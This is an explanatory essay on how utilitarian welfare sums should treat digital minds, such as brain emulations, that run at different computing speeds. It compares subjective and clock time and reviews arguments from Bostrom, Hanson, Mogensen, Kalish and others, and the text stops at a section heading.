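# Adding up welfare across minds that run at different computing speeds

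## What does it mean for one mind to run faster than another?

Utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare, where welfare means how well a life goes for whoever lives it. Adding welfare across individuals requires some measure of how much life each of them has. Calendar time works well enough for humans, because human brains all run at roughly the same speed and a year contains about as much experience for one person as for another. But a mind running on a computer could think and experience more per calendar year on a faster machine, perhaps a thousand times more, and a utilitarian would have to decide whether to count that year as one year or as a thousand. The question belongs to ethics and to welfare economics, which ranks social outcomes by how individuals fare in them.

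### Emulations and subjective time

The usual example is an emulation, the mind that would result from scanning one brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes this from a simulation, which matches a system's outward results, while an emulation reaches those results through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed that a successful emulation might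 behave like the original "possibly with a speed difference", and this possible difference gives rise to the problem of fast minds.

Nobody has emulated a human brain. Complete wiring maps at the level of single synapses exist only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, and the largest human sample mapped at that level is about one cubic millimetre, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Researchers have run much bigger models. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on a brain simulator, cites one with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,012 graphics processors. But models of that size use simplified neurons and are mainly tests of whether the hardware can run them.

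A further assumption is that an emulation would have experiences at all. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious. They name the philosopher John Searle among those whose views they reject. A reader who sides with Searle would conclude that a fast emulation has no welfare to add up.

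If emulations would be conscious, two measures of time could differ for them. Clock time, or objective duration, is what an ordinary clock beside the computer measures. Subjective time is how much time the mind experiences. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) imagine an emulation that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain while it watches a coffee mug fall. The mug seems to sink so slowly that the emulation finishes the morning paper and sends a few emails while it falls. One second on the clock corresponds to about 17 minutes of subjective time.

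Subjective time in this sense differs from how long something feels. People misjudge how much time has passed, and a stimulant can make an afternoon seem much longer. Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat such cases as distorted perception, because the drugged brain probably computes at close to its normal speed but spends less time on each thought before moving to the next. When an emulation runs on faster hardware, all its processes speed up together, and it could notice the change only by looking at the outside world.

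The speed factor, written *s*, is the number of subjective years per calendar year, with an ordinary human at *s* = 1. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), a book forecasting a society of emulations, calls a mind at *s* = 1000 a kilo-em and a mind at *s* = 0.001 a milli-em. Since a mind could change speed by moving to other hardware, *s* describes how a mind is running at a given moment, not what kind of mind it is. When *s* varies over a life, subjective time is the integral of *s* over clock time.

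All this assumes that subjective time grows in proportion to processing speed. Bostrom and Shulman explicitly assume that running the same computation in half the time generates the same quantity and quality of experience. Philosophers can accept that and still disagree about whether ethics should count subjective time or clock time.

### Faster, larger or more numerous

Someone with a thousand times the computing power that one human-speed emulation needs could run one mind at *s* = 1000, a thousand minds at *s* = 1, or perhaps one enormous mind at *s* = 1 with a thousand times as many neurons (or their equivalent) working at once. Bostrom and Shulman distinguish these possibilities by listing number of individuals or copies, duration, and scope of awareness as separate ways in which conscious experience can vary. They define duration as clock time multiplied by speed of computation, and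 they illustrate scope of awareness by comparing an alert human with a drowsy mouse.

After one calendar year, the fast mind has a thousand years of consecutive memories. The thousand minds have one year of memories each, and none remembers what happened to the others. The large mind has also lived for only one year, perhaps with more going on in each moment.

So the fast mind and the crowd each total a thousand subjective years, while the large mind has one. It is harder to say whether size adds to welfare in some other way. In a footnote to *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) think it plausible that a larger mind could contain a greater amount of maximally intense experience. In the forum thread *Sentience and clock speed*, one contributor guessed that a brain with twice as many neurons, firing just as often, would generate twice as much utility. Tomasik (2011)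 replied that extra parallel computation counts only if it enhances the feelings that the mind consciously experiences as good or bad, so more unconscious machinery would add nothing.

If he is right, brain size is a poor stand-in for speed. A faster machine speeds up feelings along with everything else, but a bigger brain's extra neurons may be in parts that don't produce feelings. Using the number of minds as a stand-in raises a different problem. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running twice.

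### What speed would cost

The case for large speed factors starts from the slowness of neurons. Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that the fastest observed neurons fire about a thousand times per second, and that the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second, half a millionth of the speed of light. They conclude that it should be physically possible for a brain to run a million times faster than a human one without changing its size or software. Such a mind would live through a year in 31 seconds and a millennium in less than nine hours. Shulman and Bostrom are a little more cautious. They compare neurons' firing rates with computer clocks that tick billions of times per second, and expect digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than humans, perhaps millions, given enough hardware.

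Comparisons like these can exaggerate the gain, because emulating one firing of a neuron takes more than one circuit cycle. In *Scales*, a chapter of his book on emulations, Hanson treats signals and computation separately. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second and circuit boards at about half the speed of light, so signals travel between one million and 300 million times faster in circuits. A neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch about ten billion times faster. We don't know how many switching cycles a program needs to emulate one firing. If 10,000 were enough, the emulation would run a million times faster than a brain. Hanson offers 10,000 as an illustration, because quite complex parallel programs fit into that many cycles, and he adds that expensive energy or cooling would lower the practical speed.

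The millionfold figure describes what physics permits, and present machines are nowhere near it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulating a mammal's brain in real time (*s* = 1) strains computing resources, memory and the connections between processors, even with simplified neurons and synapses. They estimate that a mouse brain needs around 0.1 petaFLOP/s (a hundred trillion arithmetic operations per second) and one to two terabytes of memory. A single current graphics processor can supply the arithmetic but carries at most 288 gigabytes of memory.

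For welfare, the price of speed matters more than the maximum speed, because price determines how many years of life a given budget buys. Hanson's central claim is that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range, probably at least a factor of a million above and below human speed. Brains have billions of slow cells acting at once, so one fast circuit can stand in for many neurons by updating each in turn. Doubling the emulation's speed requires assigning half as many neurons to each circuit and installing twice as many circuits, which costs about twice as much. Hanson calls the highest speed at which cost stays roughly proportional to speed the "top cheap" speed. Beyond it, as Shulman and Bostrom also expect, each further increase costs more than the last.

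At the slow end the limit comes from memory. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains Hanson's reasoning with two emulations, Anna and Ben. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben she needs about twice the computing power, but both need the same memory to hold the contents of a brain. The argument reduces to a formula, which is a derivation from Grace's account and does not appear in it. With *c* for the yearly cost of processing at human speed and *m* for the yearly cost of memory:

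cost per calendar year = *m* + *c* × *s*

cost per subjective year = *c* + *m*/*s*

When *c* × *s* is much larger than *m*, halving the speed nearly halves the total cost. Once *s* falls to about *m*/*c*, slowing down further saves little. From the relative prices of memory and processing, Hanson estimated that the slowest worthwhile speed is between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle value of one ten-billionth. A mind running at that middle value since the universe began would have experienced about a year by now.

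The analysis is open to doubt for both very fast and very slow minds. Cost rises in proportion to speed only if the work divides cleanly across more hardware. But spreading one brain over more processors increases the traffic between them, and Zanichelli and colleagues already count the bandwidth of those connections among the main bottlenecks. A thousandfold speed-up might therefore cost much more than a thousand times as much. Their other main bottleneck is memory, which seems at odds with an estimate that memory hardly matters until a mind is ten billion times slower than a human. The difference may be that a mind at human speed needs its contents in fast memory close to the processors, while a very slow one could perhaps use disks.

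Within the proportional range, though, a subjective year costs about the same at every speed, so a fixed budget buys about the same number of subjective years whether it is spent on one fast life or many slow ones. Unlike a human, a digital mind could also buy more subjective life per calendar year, at a nearly constant price. Hanson expects emulations to use the whole range, with managers and programmers running fast, retired minds running slowly and cheaply, and *s* = 1000 as the typical speed. Minds running at very different speeds would then share one world, and someone would have to weigh their interests against each other.

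### Welfare, weights and the sum

A welfare rate is how well a mind's life is going per unit of time, and the figure means nothing until one names the unit, a subjective year or a calendar year. Lifetime welfare is the welfare rate added up over the whole life. The utilitarian sum adds lifetime welfare across everyone. In its general form it gives each individual a weight, a number that multiplies that individual's figure before the addition:

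W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Plain utilitarianism sets every weight to 1 and reads each U as lifetime welfare on a scale common to all.

Economists often replace U with an expected-utility function, a set of numbers that represents one agent's choices between gambles. Suppose the worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. If the agent is indifferent between a third outcome and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, the third outcome gets 0.6. The zero and the unit are arbitrary. Multiplying every number by 1000 and adding 50 gives 50, 650 and 1050, which represent the same choices. As Shulman and Bostrom put it, the strength of a preference is defined only in relation to the same agent's other preferences. Adding two agents' numbers therefore makes no sense until they are on a common scale. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports a weighted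 sum, but it does not determine the weights.

A mind's influence is how much its welfare rate counts per calendar year, given both its weight and the measure of time. For a mind with weight *w* and speed factor *s*, influence is *w* × *s* if welfare is added up over subjective time and *w* if it is added up over clock time. Giving a mind a weight of 1000 can therefore have the same effect on the total as crediting it with a thousand years for each calendar year.

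### Slow and Quick

Take two minds of the same kind and size. Slow runs at *s* = 1 and Quick at *s* = 1000. Each exists for one calendar year and has a welfare rate of 1 per subjective year. We assume the welfare scale means the same for both, so a subjective hour is as good for Quick as for Slow. We also assume that Quick's life stays equally good for a thousand subjective years, which is generous, since Hanson expects emulated minds to grow inflexible within a few subjective centuries.

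| Time that counts | Quick's weight | Slow adds | Quick adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 1 | 1 | 1000 |
| Clock | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subjective | 1/1000 | 1 | 1 |

Slow's weight is 1 in every row. The top two rows differ because of a substantive claim about welfare, not a conversion of units. A rate of 1 per subjective year over a thousand subjective years and a rate of 1000 per calendar year over one calendar year both come to 1000. Someone who counts by the clock claims that a life of this quality adds 1 per calendar year, however much subjective time that year contains. In the bottom row, Quick does have a thousand times as much welfare, but it is discounted to the same total that counting by the clock gives.

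The choice between subjective and clock time matters when the two minds compete for a resource. Suppose the resource could either raise Quick's welfare rate by one per cent or double Slow's, in each case for the whole year. In subjective time with equal weights, Quick's gain is 10 and Slow's is 1, so Quick gets the resource. In clock time, Quick's gain is 0.01 and Slow's is still 1, so Slow gets it.

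To settle such a case, one has to decide which measure of time counts and what weights to apply under that measure. One also has to decide whom to count, because the same hardware could have run a thousand minds like Slow instead of Quick, at about the same cost and for the same total number of subjective years. Whoever owns the hardware can choose which of these populations will exist.

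## Does an hour of pain count for more in a faster mind?

Suppose Slow and Quick each have a headache for one hour by the clock, equally intense throughout. Slow experiences an hour of it, while Quick, at *s* = 1000, experiences almost six weeks. Writers on digital minds usually hold that Quick suffers far more. Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), argues that they have given no good reason to think so.

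### The case for subjective time

Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose as a general principle that when the length of an experience matters in itself, its subjective length is what counts. This doesn't cover cases where length matters for some other reason, such as when a fast emulation has promised to meet a human at noon. Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, discusses their suggestion that the choice between clock time and subjective time also affects punishment. A two-year prison sentence measured by the clock would last 2000 subjective years for Quick, while one measured in subjective time would be over in less than 18 hours.

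Bostrom and Shulman assume that speeding up a computation leaves its experience unchanged, and they claim that running a program twice generates twice as much experience as running it once. Together, these premises lead to the same answer, though the derivation is this report's own. A computer at *s* = 2 can finish an hour's worth of painful computation in 30 minutes and run it again in the next 30, so the hour contains twice the pain. But Bostrom and Shulman don't argue for either premise.

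Vacchablogga argues that five minutes of pain when time seems to pass at the normal rate is as bad as ten minutes of the same pain when time seems to pass twice as fast, because the two feel exactly the same. The argument assumes that experiences that feel exactly the same are equally good or bad in themselves. Someone might object that ten minutes contain more pain than five, since they can be divided into ten one-minute pains instead of five. Vacchablogga replies that more pain is worse only when all else is equal, and here the rate at which time seems to pass is different.

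Many people find it obvious, when they imagine their own lives running fast, that an hour of pain counts for more in a faster mind. In *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis that replies to a preprint of Mogensen's paper, Kalish describes waking up in an arcade to find that your whole life so far was a game that ran for a few minutes. Kalish cannot believe that such a life would count for only a few minutes' worth of joy and suffering. The case is different for a player who slept through the game and woke with implanted memories of a long life, because that player never lived the life they remember.

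Yet Kalish also sees why the intuition is hard to defend. Someone who counts by the clock will agree that each moment of the fast life happened and how pleasant it was, and will disagree only about how much it adds to the total. A later feeling of having lived for decades doesn't settle that disagreement, because implanted memories could produce the same feeling.

### Evidence from animals

Some animals may already experience time faster than we do. In *The Subjective Experience of Time* (2020), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Jason Schukraft estimated a roughly 70 per cent chance that some animals, for at least half of their waking day, have experiences at least twice as fast as those of some other animals. He didn't expect another hundred hours of research to move the estimate by more than ten percentage points, though he thought new experiments could push it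 below 50 per cent or above 90.

That figure concerns whether the differences exist. To argue that they matter morally, Schukraft draws an analogy with intensity. If the same electric shock hurts one animal more than another, we care about how much it hurts, not the voltage. He sees no reason to treat duration differently, so he measures the badness of a pain by multiplying its felt intensity by its felt duration.

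I doubt the analogy shows that much. Someone who measures pain by clock time also cares about the feeling rather than its cause. If you touch a stove for one second and your hand burns for an hour, the hour of pain is what matters, and that can be an hour of clock time.

The best-studied evidence for differences between species is flicker fusion, the frequency at which a flickering light starts to look continuous. For humans it is about 60 flashes per second (60 Hz). Schukraft reports 14 Hz for the European eel and 87 Hz for the domestic chicken. Mogensen adds 146 Hz for the pied flycatcher, a small songbird, and 200 to 350 Hz for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. If these rates measured subjective time directly, an hour of pain in a flycatcher would count for as much as about 2.4 hours of pain in a human.

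Schukraft gives several reasons for caution. Flicker fusion measures vision, so we can learn little from it about animals that live in the dark or rely on other senses. Brains also unconsciously process much of what the eyes take in, so sharper timing might improve an animal's reflexes without changing its experience.

Reaction times have the same weakness. Some flies startle within 5 milliseconds, while a human takes 30 to 50 milliseconds to blink at a puff of air. But reflexes like these probably bypass consciousness. People, for example, pull their hands off a hot stove before they feel the pain.

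Zebra finch calls are harder to dismiss as reflex, because the birds probably hear and answer them consciously. The calls contain sound patterns that repeat every 1.5 to 2 milliseconds, too fine for human hearing to resolve by most estimates. But Schukraft points out that a fluent speaker can follow rapid speech that a learner can't, and nobody concludes that time passes more slowly for the fluent speaker.

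Schukraft used thirteen indirect measures to estimate how many subjective moments per second different species have. He estimated that typical rates differ by at most a factor of a hundred across species, with humans near the middle, and that songbirds and honeybees have 2 to 10 times as many as humans. These estimates are rough. He notes elsewhere that only a handful of studies have tried to probe differences in subjective time directly in humans, and none has tried it in other animals.

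Flicker rates are even less informative about digital minds. A human emulation at *s* = 1000 with a fast enough camera should detect flicker up to about 60,000 Hz, because its whole visual system would run a thousand times faster. But a program could also sample 60,000 images per second and have slow experiences, or none, so we can't infer the speed of a mind's experience from the speed of its camera. With an emulation, we would already know the speed factor from the hardware, but we could not learn from that or from any flicker measurement whether an hour at that speed contains more welfare.

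### Judged duration and felt duration

Mogensen rejects the claim that if two pains have the same intensity and clock duration, and are alike in every other way that matters, the one that feels longer is worse. He argues that no account we have of what "feeling longer" consists in makes this claim plausible. He uses pain as his example and expects the conclusion to hold for pleasure too. He doesn't assume that feelings are all there is to welfare, and he notes that the duration of a desire raises a similar question.

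He begins by separating felt duration from judged duration, which is a belief about how much time has passed. Someone in pain for six minutes may always believe it lasted five, but the mistake doesn't make her any better off. So if felt duration matters, it has to be something in the experience itself.

Psychologists have some evidence that how fast time seems to pass can vary independently of how long people judge an interval to be. Droit-Volet, Wearden and colleagues found that, for sounds of up to half a minute, people's reports of how fast time was passing were unrelated to their estimates of how long the sound had lasted. The two were related for longer durations. Wearden and colleagues also warn that many reports of time flying may involve no special feeling. People may look at the clock, find it later than they thought, and infer that time went quickly.

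Felt duration would matter for ordinary human lives as well. Time tends to feel slower when we are in pain and faster when we are happy. If felt duration is the right measure, pains are worse and pleasures smaller than their clock time would imply. Mogensen observes that this would explain why the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld thinks an hour of intense happiness cannot make up for an hour of equally intense suffering.

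A further difficulty is that time wouldn't feel slow to a fast mind. Quick has always run at *s* = 1000, so an hour presumably seems to pass at the normal rate for Quick, as it does for a hummingbird or for us. Mogensen proposes finding out what changes in a human mind when time seems to slow down, then asking whether the normal level of that thing differs between minds. He considers two candidates for what changes.

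### The speed of thought

The first candidate comes from accidents. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour recalled that it "seemed like five minutes before the car came to a stop". Noyes and Kletti, who collected such reports in the 1970s, found that most of the people they interviewed also remembered thinking faster than usual. The effect is common but far from universal. In an unpublished survey cited by Schukraft, 15 of 28 pilots who had ejected from their aircraft reported that time slowed down.

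The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips explain these experiences by our awareness of both outside events and our own thoughts. When our thoughts speed up, outside events seem slow by comparison. Mogensen calls this the cognitivist theory of felt duration. Phillips holds that we notice the faster thoughts directly, while Arstila thinks we notice them through what they let us do, such as shifting attention more often or reacting sooner.

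Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007) tested part of this by putting people through a frightening free fall. The subjects overestimated how long the fall had lasted, but their vision did not become better at separating events in time. The researchers suggest that people form richer memories when they are afraid, which makes the event seem longer afterwards.

The result counts against the idea that everything in a frightened mind speeds up together. It doesn't refute Arstila and Phillips, who claim only that thought speeds up and don't expect sharper vision. It also provides very little evidence about emulations. Their vision would speed up along with everything else, so a person in free fall is a poor model of an emulation like Quick.

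Assuming the cognitivist theory is right, Mogensen can find no reason why the speed of one's thoughts relative to outside events should matter to how bad a pain is. Faster thinking may well change how much a pain hurts, because attention, dread and catastrophising all affect pain. But those effects plausibly work by changing the pain's intensity, and the comparison is between equally intense pains.

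One could object that descriptions of this kind make anything look unimportant. Pain might seem not to matter if we described it only as nerve cells firing, yet nobody concludes that it doesn't. Mogensen answers that we know pain from the inside and so have independent grounds for caring about it. We have no such knowledge of felt duration, which is why we looked for a theory of it. If the theory identifies felt duration with something that seems trivial, our vague idea of it probably made a trivial thing look important.

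Kalish accepts most of this reply but suspects that we imagine the wrong kind of fast thinking. We picture racing thoughts, which are a familiar and rather dull experience. If we sped up a person's mental processes one at a time, Kalish suggests, at some point the experience would stop resembling racing thoughts and the world would appear in slow motion. We would then have sped up the part of the mind that does the experiencing, and it is less clear that the speed of that part is irrelevant.

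There is also a simpler problem with applying Mogensen's judgement to Quick. The driver's thoughts race while the processes that produce her pain presumably run at about their normal speed. Mogensen is surely right that racing thoughts alone don't make her pain worse. But in an emulation, the processes that produce the pain also run a thousand times faster, and his judgement about the driver doesn't settle what happens then.

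Mogensen also objects to cognitivism because nobody has said what an amount of thought is. Human minds are probably similar enough to compare, but he thinks comparing very different minds may be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. This problem doesn't arise for two emulations of the same brain, since they have the same thoughts and differ only in how long they take. But calling a digital mind that doesn't copy any brain a thousand times faster than a human assumes a common unit of thought. That unit may not exist, so the mind's speed factor may have no definite value.

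### Counting frames

Mogensen's other candidate treats conscious experience as a succession of separate frames, somewhat like a film. In the nineteenth century, the biologist Karl Ernst von Baer proposed that experience works this way and that we measure time by how quickly the frames follow one another. The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme defends a modern version, in which each frame feels like one unit of time and an event feels longer the more frames it takes up.

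There is some evidence that perception comes in frames. On film, a spinning wheel can appear to turn backwards because it makes slightly less than a full turn between frames. People can also see this illusion directly in steady light, which suggests that vision takes samples too.

Herzog and colleagues (2020) ran a more exact test, using a stream of vertical lines in which some lines were shifted slightly to one side. Two shifts in opposite directions cancelled out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. The researchers then showed three shifts, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds. Only the first two cancelled, even though the last two were much closer together. If the brain continuously blended everything from the past 450 milliseconds, the last two should have interacted as well. The result makes more sense if the brain collects information for about 450 milliseconds, produces one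 percept and starts again.

Other researchers link frames to the brain's alpha rhythm, which has 8 to 12 cycles per second. A frame would then last about a tenth of a second, less than a quarter of Herzog's window, so the number of frames depends heavily on which process we think produces them. Mioni and colleagues (2020) reported that speeding up or slowing down the alpha rhythm with weak electric currents lengthened or shortened people's judgements of duration. But their task measured judged duration, which isn't the kind that matters. White (2018) also reviewed the evidence for frames and found it unpersuasive.

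If an emulation copied a brain with 450-millisecond windows, its windows at *s* = 1000 would last 0.45 milliseconds, and it would have a thousand times as many of them per hour. Experiments on vision can't determine whether that makes its headache worse, because that is a question about value.

A defender of frames might say that no explanation is needed, because one frame of pain is the basic unit and a thousand times as many frames is a thousand times as much pain. Mogensen replies that minds with continuous experience seem possible, even if ours are not like that. We could say that a minute of pain in such a mind has no number of frames, that it has infinitely many, or that the whole unbroken stretch is a single frame. If it is a single frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse than one second, provided the mind was unconscious before and after. The other two answers give equally absurd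 results when we compare pains. So the number of frames can't be what makes pain worse in general, and anyone who thinks it matters for minds like ours has to explain why.

Mogensen constructs two explanations of his own. One relies on a claim some philosophers accept, that the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity. Suppose badness is the square of intensity, and a pain flickers between intensities of 2 and 8. A mind with long frames might blur the flicker into a steady 5, with a badness of 25. A mind with shorter frames would feel the peaks and troughs, and its average badness would be (4 + 64)/2 = 34. The numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that minds average pain like this. Even if they do, a pain that is actually steady at 5 would have a badness of 25 for both minds, so the explanation doesn't cover every pain.

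The other explanation assumes that experience is interrupted by brief unconscious gaps between percepts. We wouldn't notice the gaps because we would be unconscious during them. If a higher frame rate left less time between percepts, more of each second would contain pain, which would clearly be worse.

Mogensen shows that this effect has an upper limit. If each percept lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap lasts *y*, then pain fills *x*/(*x* + *y*) of the time at the normal rate. A higher frame rate can at most close the gaps and raise that share to 1, which multiplies the time in pain by (*x* + *y*)/*x*, or 1 + *y*/*x*. Nobody knows the real values of *x* and *y*, so the figures below only illustrate the formula.

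| Percept (*x*) | Gap (*y*) | Share of time normally in pain | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 50 ms | 50% | 2 times |
| 20 ms | 80 ms | 20% | 5 times |
| 1 ms | 99 ms | 1% | 100 times |
| 1 ms | 999 ms | 0.1% | 1000 times |

Quick's headache could be a thousand times worse than Slow's only if a human with a headache were in pain for just one millisecond in every second. For a millionfold increase, the human would have to be in pain for a total of one second in every eleven and a half days, which is very hard to believe.

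The ceiling is probably too high for emulations. It assumes that percepts keep their length while the gaps between them shrink, and Mogensen says he knows of no reason to expect this even in brains. In an emulation that runs *s* times faster, every process takes 1/*s* as long, so percepts last *x*/*s*, gaps last *y*/*s*, and pain fills the same share of the hour as before. This follows from his model but is not a result in his paper. On the gap theory, then, Quick's headache is no worse than Slow's.

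The ceiling would not apply if percepts were instantaneous. Any number of them would then fit into a second, an observation Kalish credits to Michael St. Jules. But we would have to add up percepts instead of the time they fill, and we would face the problem about continuous minds again.

As Mogensen says, the gap theory amounts to a defence of clock time. On this theory, the pain is worse because it fills more clock time.

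Kalish sets frames aside for a different reason. If doubling a person's frame rate made her experience run twice as fast while the rest of her mind kept its usual pace, she would finish experiencing a conversation before it ended. Since this is absurd, extra frames alone can only make her experience more detailed. They accompany faster experience only when the rest of the mind speeds up too.

### Simone's life at different speeds

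To test the value of speed directly, we need a case in which everything speeds up, and Mogensen describes one. Tiny probes record all of Simone's neural activity from birth to death. Engineers then use the recordings to simulate her life on computers. Some runs finish in under an hour, and others take decades. If the simulations are conscious, each produces a person who has all of Simone's experiences in the same order, and none of these people can tell how fast her simulation is running.

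Many people conclude that every run contains the same amount of good and bad feeling. Since clock time differs enormously between the runs, they think the best explanation is that subjective time is what counts. Mogensen grants, for the sake of argument, that this is the best explanation if the runs are equal. But he denies that we have reason to think they are equal, and he examines two arguments for thinking so.

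One argument for measuring by subjective time is that the copies can't tell their lives apart. Mogensen asks which moments we should compare. Suppose one run of Simone's life takes an hour and another takes eighty years. Half an hour after both start, the fast Simone is forty and the slow one is a newborn, so their experiences are plainly different. The two lives match only if we compare them at the same age, which means lining them up by subjective time. That already assumes subjective time is the right measure, just as lining them up by the clock would assume that clock time is.

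Two pains can differ in how bad they are even if the moments of the two lives can be paired so that the lives are indistinguishable to the minds living them. Mogensen gives the example of a mind that feels a constant pain for exactly one second and then ceases to exist. Its memory reaches back only a few milliseconds. A second mind has the same pain for two seconds. If each time *t* in the first life is paired with the time 2*t* in the second, neither mind can tell at any point which life it has, but the two-second pain is still worse.

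The example also raises a problem for Vacchablogga's premise that two experiences are equally bad if what it is like to have them is the same. If "what it is like" refers to each moment on its own, the premise wrongly implies that the one-second and two-second pains are equally bad. If it also includes the experience's duration, the premise may be true, but we still have to decide which kind of duration it includes.

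A defender of subjective time can accept all this and keep the view. If both minds run at the same speed, the two-second mind does twice as much processing, so its pain also lasts twice as long in subjective time. Mogensen has therefore refuted an argument for the view without giving a counterexample to it. Simone's copies also differ from the two brief minds in an important way, because matching the copies by age pairs every neural event in one life with exactly one event in the other. With the brief minds, one second of events has to be matched with two seconds of events.

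That response works only if there are events to count. If a pain could be a static state in which nothing happened, a short one would differ from a long one only in clock time. Kalish lists static states as a possible counterexample to subjective time but doesn't settle whether they are one.

The second argument for equality starts from the Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. A Turing machine passes through a sequence of configurations, and the model doesn't represent how long each one lasts. According to the argument, if a mind is a computation of this sort, the time it takes can't affect what its experiences are like or how good they are.

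Mogensen thinks this mistakes a gap in the model for a fact about minds. Some critics, such as van Gelder and Port, treat the missing time as a reason to reject computational theories of the mind. Defenders usually respond by adding assumptions about how long each step takes in a real brain. Mogensen argues that, whichever side is right, experience unfolds in time, so a model that leaves time out must be incomplete.

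But the intuition about Simone doesn't depend on Turing machines. It also arises for two physically identical brains that undergo the same events, except that in one every signal travels twice as fast and every interval between firings is half as long. It still seems odd to say that the slower brain has twice as much pain. The example states how long everything takes, so it would be unfair to object that it ignores time by treating the brains as mere sequences of events. We know the durations and still judge that the pains are equally bad.

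I find that judgement hard to give up, but it just applies the disputed claim to a clear case, so it isn't an argument for the claim. Mogensen has shown that two ways of supporting the claim fail, but not that the claim is false. He describes his paper as a challenge that shifts the burden of proof.

How a computer is slowed down may also matter. Lowering a processor's clock frequency makes it wait longer between steps, while signals still travel through its circuits at about the same speed. If nothing is felt during the waits, pain fills no more clock time for a slow copy of Simone than for a fast one, and counting by clock time gives the same total for both. Mogensen notes in a footnote that gaps in experience could undermine the assumption that the runs differ in how much clock time their pains fill.

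This helps with slow minds more than with fast ones. If a processor is busy for a quarter of each cycle, removing all the waiting makes it four times faster, as the formula 1 + *y*/*x* predicts. Larger gains need another source, which for Hanson's fast emulations would be extra circuits, and with those the totals in clock time and subjective time differ again.

### Measuring by the subject

Kalish tries to give a principled reason for preferring subjective time. On what Kalish calls the container view, welfare is a substance that the world should contain more of, and minds are the vessels that hold it. It is then natural to look at how much welfare exists at each moment and add it up over clock time. On the subject view, morality starts from the individuals who matter, and welfare counts because of what it does for them. Then we should ask how much of the subject each bit of welfare happens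 to. Write *E*(*t*) for the level of welfare at clock time *t* and *T*(*t*) for the subjective time that has passed by then. The two totals are:

container view: ∫ *E*(*t*) d*t*

subject view: ∫ *E*(*t*) *T*′(*t*) d*t*

The rate at which subjective time passes, *T*′(*t*), is the speed factor *s*. With *E* fixed at 1, Quick's year comes to 1 on the container view and 1000 on the subject view, as in the first two rows of the earlier table.

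The formulas depend on the claim that a faster mind contains "more subject" per second. According to Kalish, Mogensen's main worry is that we might be our feelings and not our thoughts, in which case the speed of thought wouldn't measure how much of us there is. Kalish has a lot of sympathy with this worry and so adds a second argument, about how we measure things in the brain.

Suppose a brain processes a certain quantity of a hormone, and we then run the same brain at half speed. It takes twice as long to process the same quantity, but nobody would say it processed twice as much because each molecule took longer. Yet counting pain by the clock works that way. It samples the mind at regular intervals, so each event in a slower mind appears in more of the samples.

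Whether slowing a mind down adds to its pain depends on what pain resembles. If pain is like hormone processing, a set amount of work that the mind completes, then slowing the mind adds no pain. If pain is more like the temperature of a room, slowing the mind does add pain because the state lasts longer, as when a room stays hot for two hours instead of one.

For digital minds, I think the comparison with processing is better, for a reason that neither paper gives. If someone froze an emulation in the middle of a headache and restarted it a year later, hardly anyone would say that it had suffered for a year, although it was in the state of a mind in pain the whole time. If the emulation instead ran so slowly that it got through one second of experience in that year, someone who counts by the clock would have to say that it suffered for the full year, unless they appealed to gaps between the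 steps. Someone who counts subjective time could say that it suffered for one second, which is close to the frozen mind's zero. The same reasoning applies to pleasure, where counting by the clock would make a happy life better the more slowly it ran.

None of this proves that subjective time is the right measure, and anyone still unsure needs a way to compare Quick's pain with Slow's. An average weighted by the probability of each theory gives different answers depending on whose hour of pain is set to 1. Suppose you give subjective time a 10 per cent chance of being right and clock time 90 per cent. If Slow's hour counts as 1, the expected badness of Quick's hour is 0.1 × 1000 + 0.9 × 1 = 100.9, so Quick's pain counts about a hundred times as much. If Quick's hour counts as 1 instead, the expected badness of Slow's hour is 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 1, or about 0.9, so Quick's pain counts only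 about 1.1 times as much. (Neither calculation comes from the sources.) The answers differ by a factor of about ninety, even though the probabilities are the same, because the two theories don't share a unit of badness and setting one mind's hour to 1 creates one. Humans will be inclined to fix Slow's hour because Slow's pain is like theirs, but Quick could fix its own for the same reason.

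## Does speed matter if welfare is getting what one wants?

A headache involves some amount of pain per hour, whether the hour is measured by the clock or in subjective time, but desires are different. According to the desire theory of welfare, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. On the standard version, they need not feel satisfied or even know that they got it. If you want a stranger to recover from an illness and the stranger recovers, your desire is fulfilled once. It is hard to see how running at *s* = 1000 could make it a thousand times as fulfilled.

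Most desire theorists agree that stronger desires count for more. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, reports less agreement on whether it matters how long someone has had the desire. If duration doesn't matter, a fast mind gains no extra welfare from having wanted the same thing for more subjective years.

### Alice, Bob and the wall

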